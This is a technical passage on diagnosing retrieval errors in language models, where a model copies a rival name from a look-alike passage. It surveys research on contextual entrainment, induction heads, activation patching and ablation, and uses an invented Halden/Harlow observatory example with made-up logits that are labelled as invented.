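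This is evidence that restoring attention to diluted text can improve answers, but the bonus may not help with look-alikes. The method selects tokens until they cover at least 95% of the retrieval heads' attention. In the first worked example, "Moe" had 0.705 of the attention and "Lang" had 0.259, so the selection would include both. Adding the same bonus to both scores takes attention away from the rest of the prompt but leaves the ratio between the two names at 2.7 to 1. If a head had given "Lang" more attention than "Moe" before the bonus, it would still do so afterward, by the same ratio.

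## Ruling out a general pull towards words already in the context

Contextual entrainment could raise the logit of "Lang" even without a match on "founded by". If it accounted for most of that logit, rewording the passages would do little good, so the tester should measure it before attributing the error to the phrase match.

### A word gains by being there

Niu and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete "Greece is located on the continent of" after one of three texts: "Japan is in Asia", a differently worded sentence about the size of Asia, or the single word "Asia". All three shifted the model towards "Asia". The single word has no preceding phrase for an induction head to match.

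The main experiment tested five models from the GPT-2 and Llama families on about 15 kinds of facts, such as capitals and currencies. Each prompt joined a short context to a question, for example "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are". The researchers recorded the logit and probability of the word from the context, with and without that context. The figures below are averages for Llama-3.1-8B over all kinds of facts.

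| Context | Example | Word measured | Logit without, with | Probability without, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | On the inside, bananas are white | white | 8.94, 13.02 | 0.48%, 3% |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa | Ottawa | 3.05, 7.96 | 0.008%, 0.25% |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion | 3.19, 7.19 | 0.03%, 0.35% |
| False | On the inside, bananas are green | green | rises more than for a true sentence | – |

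Niu and colleagues report that the probability of these words can rise 10- to 100-fold. In the averages above, it rises about 30-fold for irrelevant sentences, about 10-fold for random words, and only about sixfold for related sentences, whose words were plausible answers to begin with.

These are large increases from very small numbers. Even after a related sentence, the wrong word had a probability of about 3%, against 47% for the right answer. A related sentence can make clear what kind of answer is expected, and the right answer's logit rose by 0.75 after one. It fell by about 1.2 after an irrelevant or random sentence.

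Each row measures different words with different starting points. The logit rises by about 4 in both the related and the random rows, but this doesn't show that a sentence in the question's format adds nothing.

False statements had a stronger effect than true ones in Niu's prompts, where the false sentence concerns another subject, as a same-format rival does. "Japan is in Africa" pulled the model towards "Africa" more than "Japan is in Asia" pulled it towards "Asia". This difference requires the model to have learned something about Japan. It has learned nothing about an invented Harlow Observatory, so a false founder should pull no harder than a true one. With real institutions, an error in the look-alike passage could make that passage more distracting.

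### What separates it from induction

The two effects have different triggers, and so they predict different things about the Halden prompt.

| | Induction | Contextual entrainment |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The current word, or a longer phrase, occurred earlier | The word itself occurred earlier |
| What gains | The word that followed the match | Any word in the prompt |
| "Lang" in a sentence about the weather | No gain | Gain |
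| Harlow sentence reworded so that "Lang" no longer follows "by" | The gain disappears | The gain remains |
| "Moe" against "Lang" | Equal gains unless the match reaches the key name | Similar gains, since both names are present |

Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, separated the two effects inside individual heads. Their prompts contained a pair of words and later repeated the first one. In the running example, the pair would be "by Lang" and the later cue "by". They then replaced only the first word of the pair, as if "by Lang" now read "for Lang" and the later cue were still "by".

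The test covered ten copying heads in each of five models. After the change, the typical copying head kept between 7 and 26% of its push towards the second word, depending on the model. Heads selected for induction kept between −1 and 4%. Most of the push therefore depended on the match, but some of it did not. The same head can produce both kinds of push, so sorting heads into two types would not separate the error into its two sources.

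These percentages cover only the direct contributions of the chosen heads, and percentages measured on short artificial patterns may not hold for a page of retrieved text.

### Finding the heads with on/off switches

Niu and colleagues looked for the heads behind the effect in Llama-3.1-8B by training a set of switches, one for each head:

1. Each switch multiplies its head's output by 1 or 0. A learnable number sets how likely the switch is to be on.
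2. At each training step, the method draws the switch positions at random from those likelihoods and runs the model on prompts with a distracting context.
3. It computes a loss, which is low when the right answer beats the wrong one and few heads are off.
4. It adjusts the learnable numbers to lower the loss. A hard switch has no useful gradient, so the method borrows the gradient of a smooth curve.

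Written out, the loss is

$$
\text{loss}=\ell_{\text{wrong}}-\ell_{\text{right}}+\lambda\cdot(\text{average chance that a head is off})
$$

where $\ell$ is a logit and $\lambda$ sets the price of switching heads off. Training all the switches together lets the search find heads that matter only in combination, which testing one head at a time would miss.

The search switched off 30 to 110 heads for each kind of fact, or roughly 3 to 10% of the total, including 36 for capital cities. The table shows the results on capital-city questions that were not used in the search.

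| | No context, heads on | Context, heads on | Context, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of the right answer | 19.51 | 20.68 | 21.21 |
| Logit of the distracting word | 8.75 | 12.99 | 8.01 |
| Average rank of the distracting word | 1,757 | 38 | 1,290 |

Switching the heads off brought the distracting word almost back to its level without the context, and lowered scores on tests of spelling correction and translation by at most about three percentage points. However, the right answer had an average rank of 1.00 in all these conditions, so the pull that the experiment removed had not been strong enough to cause a mistake.

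The heads also do more than favour words in the prompt. In one example, the context was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Moscow" rose to fourth place among the model's predictions, but "Berlin", which was not in the prompt, rose to second. With the heads off, "Moscow" fell to 68th and "Berlin" to 53rd. So the heads also promoted the real capital of Germany, which looks more like mixing up the two countries than repeating a word.

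The loss rewards any change that widens the gap between the right and wrong answers, so the search can pick induction heads, heads that confuse two subjects, and heads that respond merely to a word's presence in the context. Finding that these heads contribute to "Lang" would not show which mechanism is responsible.

The list of heads also varies from run to run. When the researchers repeated the capital-city search five times, each run selected 60 to 96 heads. Any two runs shared 32 to 55% of their combined heads, compared with 3 to 5% expected by chance.

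Niu and colleagues concluded that each kind of fact has its own set of heads. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more sharing in the same model. They ran the search separately on 19 kinds of fact and once on a mixture. Of the 80 heads from the mixed search, 75 also appeared in at least one of the separate searches. Switching off all 80 undid the distraction about as well as switching off a set tailored to each kind of fact, and did less damage to ordinary fact recall. So a mixed list would be a better starting point for questions about founders than a list made from capital cities.

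Their prompts also combine the wrong answer's presence with a matching phrase. A typical one reads "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", where "Tokyo" follows "is", the word that ends the prompt. Adding such a first sentence reduced the right answer's lead by 3.86 logits on average, counting only the three quarters of cases in which the model had favoured the right answer and the sentence reduced its lead by at least 0.5. This average doesn't show how much the word "Tokyo" alone would have reduced the lead.

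### Whole sentences

A model that has just written "The Harlow Observatory was founded by" will nearly always go on to "Lang", and that continuation would be correct. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, asked how much more likely a model becomes to repeat an entire sentence from its context. They tested 26 models from seven families on factual questions and on survey questions about values. For a context sentence $c$ of $n$ tokens and a question $q$, their measure is

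$$
\mathcal E=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log P(c_i\mid c,q,c_{<i})-\log P(c_i\mid q,c_{<i})\Big]
$$

Here $c_{<i}$ is the part of the sentence before token $i$, which the researchers supply regardless of what the model would have written. On factual questions, the measure averaged 2.02 across the six models used to search for heads, so each token of the sentence became about 7.5 times as likely on average.

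Liu and Chu's results combine the effect of a word's presence in the context with the effect of induction, which makes this measure less useful for the Halden diagnosis. Once the researchers have supplied "The Harlow", the rest of the sentence is a phrase match, which induction heads are good at continuing. Suppose that presence adds 1 to the log-probability of each of the seven words and induction adds 2 to each of the last five. The measure would be 17/7, or 2.43, and more than half of it would come from induction.

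They used the same kind of search for heads, then kept those that at least half of the separate searches had switched off. These made up 2 to 4% of the heads in each model. The table gives averages over the six models on factual questions. In the last column, the context was a true sentence about another subject.

| Heads switched off | Sentence measure | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
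|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads, same number as the shared heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared heads | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Heads found for each kind of fact | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

Switching off the shared heads nearly halved the measure, but restored only 3.8 of the 16.8 points of accuracy that the model had lost because of the context. Switching off the heads found for each kind of fact removed the effect almost completely but restored only 1.4 points, partly because it also damaged the model's recall. Much of the lost accuracy probably had causes other than repeating the sentence, since the accuracy figures count every wrong answer, whether or not the model took it from the context. They do show that an unneeded sentence can cause real mistakes, which Niu's capital-city test did not show.

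### Larger models

In *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of context raised the logit of its word in seven Cerebras-GPT models. The table compares the smallest and largest models.

| Context | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False statement about the question's own subject | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| True sentence of the same kind, other subject | 7.06 | 3.90 |
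| Unrelated true sentence | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The changes roughly follow a power law. Each doubling in model size reduces the pull of a false statement by about a fifth and increases the pull of a random word by about 16%. The Pythia models showed the same trends.

The same-format sentence is the row most similar to the Harlow sentence. After such a sentence, the smallest model gave the wrong answer a logit 4.1 higher than the right one on average, while the largest gave the right answer a logit 4.4 higher. Larger models seem better at telling when a sentence is about another subject, even though they are more easily influenced by stray words. The researchers interpret this as two separate abilities that grow together, but they studied only the models' outputs, not their internals.

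Liu and Chu also found that the effect weakens with size. On the survey questions, their measure fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) to 3.35 in the largest they tested (32 billion). True sentences about other subjects followed the same trend. The effect of false ones grew slightly with size, whereas in Cerebras-GPT it fell to a quarter. One possible reason is that the sentence measure also rises when a model is better at continuing a phrase. In both studies, larger models were less affected by look-alike passages that were true of their own subject. Neither study tested a model above 72 billion parameters.

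### No competing evidence passage

In Niu's, Liu and Chu's, and Zheng and Shi's experiments, and in the Cerebras-GPT comparison, the right answer came from the model's memory and never appeared in the context. This differs from the Halden prompt in two ways that have opposite effects.

The model already favours the right answer from memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, that answer had a logit of about 17 before any context appeared, so a word with a logit of 3 could not overtake it by gaining 4. "Moe" has no such advantage, because everything that favours it has to come from the prompt. A pull that was harmless in these studies could therefore matter much more for "Moe".

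However, "Moe" is also in the prompt, so much of the pull should cancel in the logit difference. In the published experiments, only the wrong word appeared in the prompt, so their figures overstate how much entrainment can affect the choice between two names that both appear there.

One test in *The Intrusion Pathway* comes closer to retrieval. Kukreja and colleagues gave four models questions and the two passages needed to answer them, then added unneeded Wikipedia paragraphs. Stopping about ten heads from attending to the context at the last position restored about half of the accuracy lost to the extra paragraphs. The researchers had chosen these heads because, when irrelevant text came before a question, the heads attended to it and contributed less to the right answer.

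The loss came mainly from the question's own words contributing less, and hardly at all from the irrelevant text directly lowering the answer's score. A look-alike passage could similarly lower the score of "Moe" without copying anything, so the tester should record the logits of both names.

None of the 20 highest-scoring heads of this kind was among Niu's 36 capital-city heads. Chance alone would give no overlap about half the time, so this shows only that the two lists have no special connection.

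### Three controls for the wrong name

The tester needs a baseline prompt without "Lang" and three prompts that contain it: alone, in a sentence with other wording, and in the full look-alike. Only the second line of the prompt changes, and it is always eight tokens long if each word and full stop counts as one. All logits in the table are invented.

| Sentence in place of the Harlow sentence | Logit of "Moe" | Logit of "Lang" | Logit difference |
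|---|---|---|---|
| Weather was mild all month. Table. | 14.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Weather was mild all month. Lang. | 13.8 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| The Harlow Observatory's creator was named Lang. | 13.6 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| The Harlow Observatory was founded by Lang. | 13.5 | 14.0 | −0.5 |

From the baseline to the full look-alike, "Lang" gains 11.0. Subtracting each row from the next splits that gain:

- 4.0 (36%) comes from the name's presence.
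- 2.5 (23%) comes from a sentence that makes Lang the founder of an observatory.
- 4.5 (41%) comes from the wording that matches the cue.

Niu and colleagues found that meaning changes the strength of entrainment, so some of the 2.5 in the middle part may be entrainment, but it could also come from the model confusing Halden with Harlow. In this invented case, entrainment therefore accounts for between 4.0 and 6.5 of the gain. The model answers correctly in the first three rows, so the matching phrase pushes it into the error, though the other two parts contribute.

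Entrainment can account for a large share of Lang's gain without being responsible for the choice of "Lang" over "Moe". The tester should also measure how much appearing in the context raises the logit of "Moe", by replacing the Halden sentence with "Weather was mild all month. Table." and then with "Weather was mild all month. Moe." Suppose the logit rises from 3.2 to 7.1. Appearing in the context then adds 3.9 to the logit of "Moe" and 4.0 to that of "Lang", so it favours the wrong name by only 0.1. If it added 1.0 for "Moe" and 4.0 for "Lang", a general pull could explain much of the error.

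Such an imbalance is possible because words differ in how much they gain. In Niu's results for Llama-3.1-8B, the average gain from a random word was about 2.5 to 5.7, depending on the kind of question. A published average can't replace the measurement, which the tester should repeat with several pairs of surnames, swapping the founders each time.

The split also assumes that the parts' effects add up, and they may not. In the table, the phrase's effect is measured with the name and the subject already in place, so a head that responds to both the name's presence and the phrase could make that effect look stronger than it would be alone. Testing the phrase first is hard because any sentence containing "Observatory was founded by Lang" is also about an observatory's founder. The shares are therefore rough, and a difference of a few percentage points between two models would mean little.

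Many hosted models return probabilities instead of logits. The log of the ratio of the probabilities of "Moe" and "Lang" equals their logit difference, so the tester can still fill in the last column when the provider lists both names. In the baseline, "Lang" may be too unlikely to appear in the list. The tester can then compare against the row with the name alone. This comparison can show whether the error needs the matching phrase, but not how much the name's presence adds.

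## Testing whether the heads caused the wrong answer

By this stage the investigator has a list of heads that attend to "Lang" and raise its logit above that of "Moe". To test whether those heads caused the wrong answer, the investigator has to change what they do and run the model again to see whether it answers "Moe".

### Why attention to the wrong passage is not proof

A head can attend to a word in the prompt without making the model answer with it. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) replaced the answer in short texts with something unrelated, such as a dash. The models answered from memory instead of from the text, but one head still attended strongly to the replacement.

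A head can also attend to a word because the model already favours it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that attends to words the model is about to produce and lowers their logits. If such a head attends to "Lang", the model already favours "Lang", and switching the head off would make the error worse.

Heads that influence the answer may spend much of their attention outside the relevant passage. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) looked for heads that read a passage and affect which option a model selects. Replacing the outputs of eight such heads moved the answers towards those of another run. Yet these heads gave the passage only about 40% of their attention when the model was reading the text of the target answer. The paper uses attention to describe the heads and measures their effect separately.

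### Three runs of the model

Activation patching copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the Halden error, they would be:

1. Run a clean prompt, in which a harmless sentence such as "The weather in June greatly surprised Lang" replaces the Harlow sentence. Save the suspected heads' outputs at the final "by".
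2. Run the failing prompt, with the Harlow sentence in place.
3. Run the failing prompt again, but replace the suspected heads' outputs at "by" with the saved ones.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one corresponds to the same position in the other. The investigator records the logit difference, $\text{LD}$, in each run. The share restored is

$$
\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}}-\text{LD}_{\text{failing}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}}-\text{LD}_{\text{failing}}}
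$$

All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Run | Logit of "Moe" | Logit of "Lang" | Logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 14.5 | 11.5 | +3.0 | 100% |
| Failing prompt | 13.5 | 14.5 | −1.0 | 0% |
| Failing prompt, suspected heads patched | 14.1 | 12.7 | +1.4 | 60% |
| Failing prompt, as many random heads patched | 13.6 | 14.4 | −0.8 | 5% |

The look-alike passage lowered the logit difference in favor of the right answer by 4.0. The patch restored 2.4 of that, enough for the model to answer "Moe". Patching a few random heads restored almost nothing, so the improvement depends on which heads are patched.

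One random set of heads is too few for a control. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) compared the five most important heads for a copying task in GPT-2 small with 1,000 random sets of five. Removing one of the selected heads lowered the right word's probability by about a third on average, compared with 3% for random heads and 5% for random heads from the same layers. None of the random sets lowered it as much as the selected set did. Huang also selected the heads on half of the examples and measured their effect on the other half, so that lucky results on the first half could not inflate it.

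Varying the source of the saved outputs also helps. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) repeated its patches with outputs from a prompt that had the same rule but different words. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) took one of its patches from an unrelated item. An investigator could save the outputs from a clean prompt about a different observatory and founder. If these restore "Moe" just as well, the patch is not supplying the link between Halden and Moe. It may only be removing a push towards "Lang", or it may carry the founder's place in the list.

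### What a restored answer establishes

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions of patching. Putting clean outputs into the failing run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the right answer. Putting the failing run's outputs into the clean run tests whether the clean outputs were necessary for it. Suppose the reverse patch lowers the clean logit difference from +3.0 to +0.8. That drop is 55% of the gap between the two runs, which need not match the 60% from the other direction.

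A successful patch doesn't show that the fault lies in the patched heads, either. A late copying head's output from the clean run already reflects clean information from every earlier layer, so patching it in could restore "Moe" even if the fault lay in an earlier head that misdirected the copying head, as the S-inhibition heads can misdirect GPT-2's name movers. To check, the investigator can patch only the earlier heads and let the copying heads recompute their outputs. If the answer recovers about as well, the copying heads were responding to bad input from the earlier heads.

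An investigator can't estimate the joint effect of several heads by adding up the effects of patching each one separately. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects. The investigator should patch the suspected heads one at a time to rank them, then all together to measure their joint effect.

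### Choosing the clean prompt

Patching can reveal only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts, so the choice of clean sentence determines which explanation we are testing.

| Second sentence of the clean prompt | What differs from the failing prompt | What a successful patch points to |
|---|---|---|
| The weather in June greatly surprised Lang | The subject and the wording | Heads that respond to any rival founder |
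| The Harlow Observatory's creator was named Lang | The wording | Heads that follow the phrase |
| The Zurich Observatory was founded by Lang | The key name | Heads that compare key names |

"Lang" appears in all three, so its presence alone cannot explain the difference. The investigator can use only clean prompts that the model answers correctly, because if the model still outputs "Lang" with the Zurich sentence, there is no right answer to restore.

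Zhang and Nanda found that the heads patching detects depend on which words in the prompt are changed. In sentences like "John and Mary went to the office, and John gave a book to", patching detected only one of the three name mover heads when they changed the second "John". When they changed the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method detected all three.

Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of important words, which doesn't require a matching sentence. The same study advises against this when a matched prompt is available. It found that noise damaged the circuit in ways unrelated to the question being tested. On clean sentences, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name, but under noise they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the S-inhibition heads then recovered 49% of the lost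 logit difference, compared with 104% when the corrupted prompt was an ordinary sentence with the names swapped.

### Patching the pattern or the output

A head's output depends on where it attends and on what it reads there, and the investigator can patch either part. Patching only the attention pattern gives the head its attention weights from the clean prompt, but it still reads from the failing prompt. The table compares two invented heads. The rows on copying show how much full attention to each name would add to that name's logit.

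| | Head C | Head E |
|---|---|---|
| Failing run: attention to "Moe" and "Lang" | 0.26, 0.71 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Failing run: copying of "Moe" and "Lang" | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| Clean run: attention to "Moe" and "Lang" | 0.71, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.45 |
| Clean run: copying of "Moe" and "Lang" | 4, 4 | 4, 2 |
| Effect on the logit difference, unpatched | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Effect with the pattern patched | +2.4 | −0.9 |
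| Effect with the whole output patched | +2.4 | +0.9 |

Head C makes a matching error, and patching in its clean attention pattern repairs it completely. Head E has the same attention pattern in both runs, so only patching its output helps. Its error is in the copying step, because it reads information at "Lang" in the failing prompt that it didn't read in the clean one. The vector at "Moe" cannot be the cause, because the two prompts are identical up to that word.

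A head's fixed weights might also make it copy "Lang" more strongly than "Moe" in every prompt. This test won't isolate that bias because the clean run has it too. The investigator would have to swap the founders, as in the earlier tests.

*Copy Suppression* tests what a head reads and what it writes separately, by removing parts of each. One ablation keeps only what the head reads from the words the model is already predicting most strongly, and replaces the rest with averages. Another keeps only the part of the head's output that lowers the logit of the attended word. If the model performs about as well with only these parts left, they account for most of what the head does.

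A simpler intervention stops the head from attending to the look-alike. Blocking the attention before the softmax does two things at once, which Kukreja and colleagues write as

$$
o_{\text{masked}}-o=-P+\frac{a}{1-a}\,U
$$

Here $o$ is the head's output, $P$ is the part it read from the blocked text, $U$ is the part it read from everything else, and $a$ is the share of attention that went to the blocked text. The mask removes $P$ and scales up $U$. In the first worked example, blocking "Lang" raises the head's contribution to the logit difference from 1.78 to 3.81. About half of that increase comes from removing "Lang" and half from copying "Moe" more strongly.

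Kukreja and colleagues tested the removal and the amplification separately. The removal accounted for most of the drop in the distracting words' scores, while the amplification raised the right answer's score. An improvement after masking is therefore weak evidence that the head had been copying the wrong name. Setting the weight to zero after the softmax, as He and colleagues did, avoids the amplification.

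### Zero, mean or resampled output

Ablation removes a head's contribution instead of replacing it with the head's output from a chosen clean run. The investigator still has to decide what to put in its place.

Replacing a head's output with zero is easiest, but later layers weren't trained with a head missing, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over many texts, which is closer to normal. Heimersheim and Nanda call this slightly more principled than using zero, since an activation of zero has no special meaning. Mean ablation still removes everything the head does, including work unrelated to choosing a founder. Resampled ablation inserts the head's output from another specific prompt. This is the same as patching failing outputs into a clean run, and it changes only what differs between the prompts. For the Halden error,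 it is the best of the three whenever a matched prompt exists.

Mean ablation is useful when no matched prompt exists, for example when every passage in a long collection follows the same template. Zero ablation is adequate for a quick first look at which heads matter.

Whichever value the investigator uses, it has to replace the head's output before the layer mixes its heads together. In GPT-2, each layer puts the outputs of its heads side by side and then mixes them with one matrix. Huang found code that removed a head by zeroing a slice of the layer's result after the mixing, which deletes part of every head's output. The effects this code assigned to the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the top five heads had none in common. Neither method raised an error. A simple check is to confirm that the intervention changes only the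 chosen head's slice before the mixing.

### Logit difference or probability

Measuring by probability exaggerates the effect of patches that push a name past its rival. If we ignore all other words, the invented logit differences of +3.0, −1.0 and +1.4 give "Moe" probabilities of 0.95, 0.27 and 0.80. The patch therefore reversed 78% of the drop in probability but 60% of the drop in logit difference. The change in probability also depends on the starting point. Adding 1.2 to the logit difference raises the probability of "Moe" by 28 percentage points from −1.0 but by only 4 from −4.0, although the head changed the logit difference by the same amount both times.

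Measuring the right answer's probability can also miss heads that work against that answer. Zhang and Nanda missed one of GPT-2 small's two known heads of this kind when they measured probability, but found both when they measured logit difference. The right name's probability in the corrupted run was only 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference also has a weakness. It can rise when a patch simply damages the model, because damage makes all the predictions more alike, and "Lang", which starts with the highest logit, can fall the most. Suppose a patch lowers "Moe" from 13.5 to 8.0 and "Lang" from 14.5 to 8.1. The logit difference rises from −1.0 to −0.1, which the formula counts as 22.5% restored, even though the logit for the right answer fell by 5.5. Recording both logits, as in the first table of this section, makes this problem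 visible. In the 60% example, by contrast, "Moe" went up and "Lang" went down.

Users care about accuracy, but it is too coarse a measure for finding heads. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones, so no ablation could lower the arithmetic score. Ablating a head could also make the model much less confident in its copying without changing any answers. Accuracy is more useful at the end, to check how many wrong answers the patch corrects.

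### Removing induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They used mean ablation, with averages from 500 texts of 3,000 tokens. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

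In one task, the model saw ten labelled examples and then had to label a new sequence. Letter sequences such as "X H X H" were labelled "Foo" and random sequences were labelled "Bar". In another task, the labels marked pairs of word types, such as a fruit followed by an animal. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In another version of the experiment, the researchers also left the heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed an earlier token of the same kind.

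| Model and task | Unchanged | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Induction pattern blocked in those heads | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 72.5 | 61.2 | 84.1 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |

Removing even 1% of the heads, about ten in Llama-3-8B, lowered that model's score on the repeated letters by 31.6 points, compared with 5.4 for random heads. Blocking the pattern in Llama-3-8B caused most of the drop that removal did, so the heads matter largely because of where they attend. In InternLM2-20B, blocking caused a larger drop than removal, possibly because the researchers blocked attention before the softmax, so the heads attended to other tokens and copied those instead.

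On ordinary classification tasks, the researchers measured how much accuracy improved when the prompt included ten examples instead of none. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1% of the heads, all of them induction heads, cut that improvement by 63.8% on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences. Removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a hate-speech task, removing induction heads reduced the improvement no more than removing random ones did.

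These results show that such heads contribute to correct answers, so removing them may not fix the Halden error. On the letter task, removing them left Llama-3-8B close to guessing between the labels. Both labels follow an earlier colon, just as both founders follow an earlier "by". An exact match on that one token could not have distinguished the labels, so the heads must have used more of the context. In the Halden prompt, removing the same heads could make "Lang" more common.

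The researchers identified the heads by prefix-matching score alone and did not check whether each head copies. They also point out that their tests cannot show whether other mechanisms do the same job.

### Suppressing one answer or copying in general

A head may appear to correct errors when it only discourages copying. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a replication of three earlier studies, examined this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B. The models were given prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is" and could either repeat the false word or recall the true one.

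Earlier work had found a few heads that favoured the true word. Campregher and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, multiplying it by ten raised the share of true answers from 4% to 53%. When they did the same to random heads in the same layers, the model still mostly repeated the false word.

The heads could be recognising falsehoods, or they could be suppressing whatever word the prompt invites the model to copy. To find out which, the researchers put the true word in the prompt, so that copying gave the right answer. If the heads acted only against false words, strengthening them should have made little difference, but GPT-2 small's accuracy fell below 90% when their attention was multiplied by five and below 70% when it was multiplied by ten. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy also fell below 70% at ten, and it often wrote "the" or "also" instead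 of the right answer. The heads seem to suppress copying in general.

Strengthening a head may change the model's answer on the failing prompt from "Lang" to "Moe" only because the head suppresses copying and happens to attend mostly to "Lang" there. The same head would make "Moe" less likely on a prompt where it attends to "Moe". Investigators should therefore repeat every successful intervention on prompts that the model already answers correctly and on prompts with the founders swapped.

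### Experiments on multi-document errors

Few experiments have changed specific heads while other documents were misleading the model, and the closest ones differ from the Halden case in important ways.

*Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) uses the most similar prompts, each with 20 documents, one of which held the answer. The method finds the heads that attend most to that document while the model writes. Increasing their attention to it reduced distraction, which suggests that low attention to the right document causes some errors. This doesn't show that the model was copying an answer from another document, because extra attention to the right one could also correct an answer the model produced from memory.

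*CAFE* (2025) uses retrieval heads to separate likely evidence from distracting documents, then shifts attention in every head towards that evidence. Because the method changes every head, it cannot show which ones caused an error. If the retrieval heads attended more to the Harlow passage than to the correct one, the method would increase attention to the wrong document.

When Kukreja and colleagues added unneeded Wikipedia paragraphs to the supporting passages, masking about ten heads recovered about half of the lost accuracy, while replacing the whole vector at the final token with the one from a clean run recovered 85.5%. The larger figure is weak evidence about which heads caused the errors, because the vector already contains the results of all earlier layers' processing of the clean prompt. The researchers had also chosen the ten heads using unrelated text. In their example of a same-format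 sentence, "The capital of France is Paris" raised the logit of "Berlin" as the capital of Germany by 1.8, so the sentence helped the model instead of misleading it.

Basu and colleagues studied answers that models copy from a text. They replaced the outputs of about ten heads at the last token with those from a corrupted prompt, which made the copied answer very unlikely. The average score was above 0.95 on a measure that equals 1 when the answer's probability is zero. Removing the connections from these heads lowered accuracy on three question-answering datasets more than removing random ones did. In a separate test, increasing attention to the answer in the text when a model was answering from memory switched 92% of the answers to the text. These heads can clearly determine an answer, but in these tests the text competed with the model's memory, not with a second passage.

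*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) built pairs of prompts with the same key, answer and positions. The clean version had random filler, and the corrupted version repeated a competing word throughout the filler, usually 12 times. Patching between such pairs is almost the test needed for the Halden error, but the repeated word is not part of a statement about an observatory, so the setup is closer to contextual entrainment than to a look-alike passage.

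In the missing experiment, a researcher would collect many prompts that include a rival passage in the same format, and keep those on which the model gives the rival's answer. They would then replace the heads' activations with those from matched clean prompts and report the logits of both the correct name and the rival name. None of these steps is technically difficult with an open model.

### Signs of a false conclusion

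Ablating an important head can have little effect because other heads compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which other components made up for about 70% of the lost effect. If ablating head C removed its push of −1.8 towards "Lang" and other heads restored 70% of it, the logit difference would improve by only about 0.5. Ablating the heads jointly reveals more, although further heads may then compensate. Patching clean outputs into the failing run is less affected by compensation, because a single correct copying head may be enough to restore "Moe".

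Damage to unrelated answers suggests that an intervention disrupted something the model uses more generally. Kukreja and colleagues replaced the final-token outputs of all heads in the middle layers with those from a run without the irrelevant text. This recovered 41 to 90% of the logit that the right answer had lost, but when the added text was helpful, the same replacement removed 45 to 87% of its benefit. Masking about 20 heads, including some that the model also uses to read helpful text, recovered an average of 30.5% of the lost accuracy over four tasks. Masking about ten heads without that double role recovered 56.9%.

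Even if the selected heads affect a task much more than random heads do, they may not be specific to that task. Three of Huang's top five heads were in the first layer, where no head can perform induction because induction needs a head in an earlier layer to mark each token. Huang also compared the damage to copying with the damage to arithmetic. The extra damage to copying was only suggestively larger than it was for random heads (p = 0.078), and the result was weaker in a larger run (p = 0.274). An investigator should apply the patch or mask to other questions about the same passages, such as where the Halden Observatory stands, and to questions that need no passage.

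Results may also hold for only one template. Campregher and colleagues varied the wording of both the false sentence and the sentence the model had to complete. The direct wording is "The official language of Australia is". The indirect wording introduces the subject with "Consider" and states the fact in a new sentence. The table gives the percentage of true answers from GPT-2 small when the attention of the selected heads is multiplied by one (unchanged), five or ten.

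| False sentence | Sentence to complete | ×1 | ×5 | ×10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 4.1 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Indirect | Indirect | 0.5 | 29.0 | 44.8 |
| Direct | Indirect | 6.0 | 61.8 | 39.2 |
| Indirect | Direct | 21.9 | 76.5 | 54.3 |

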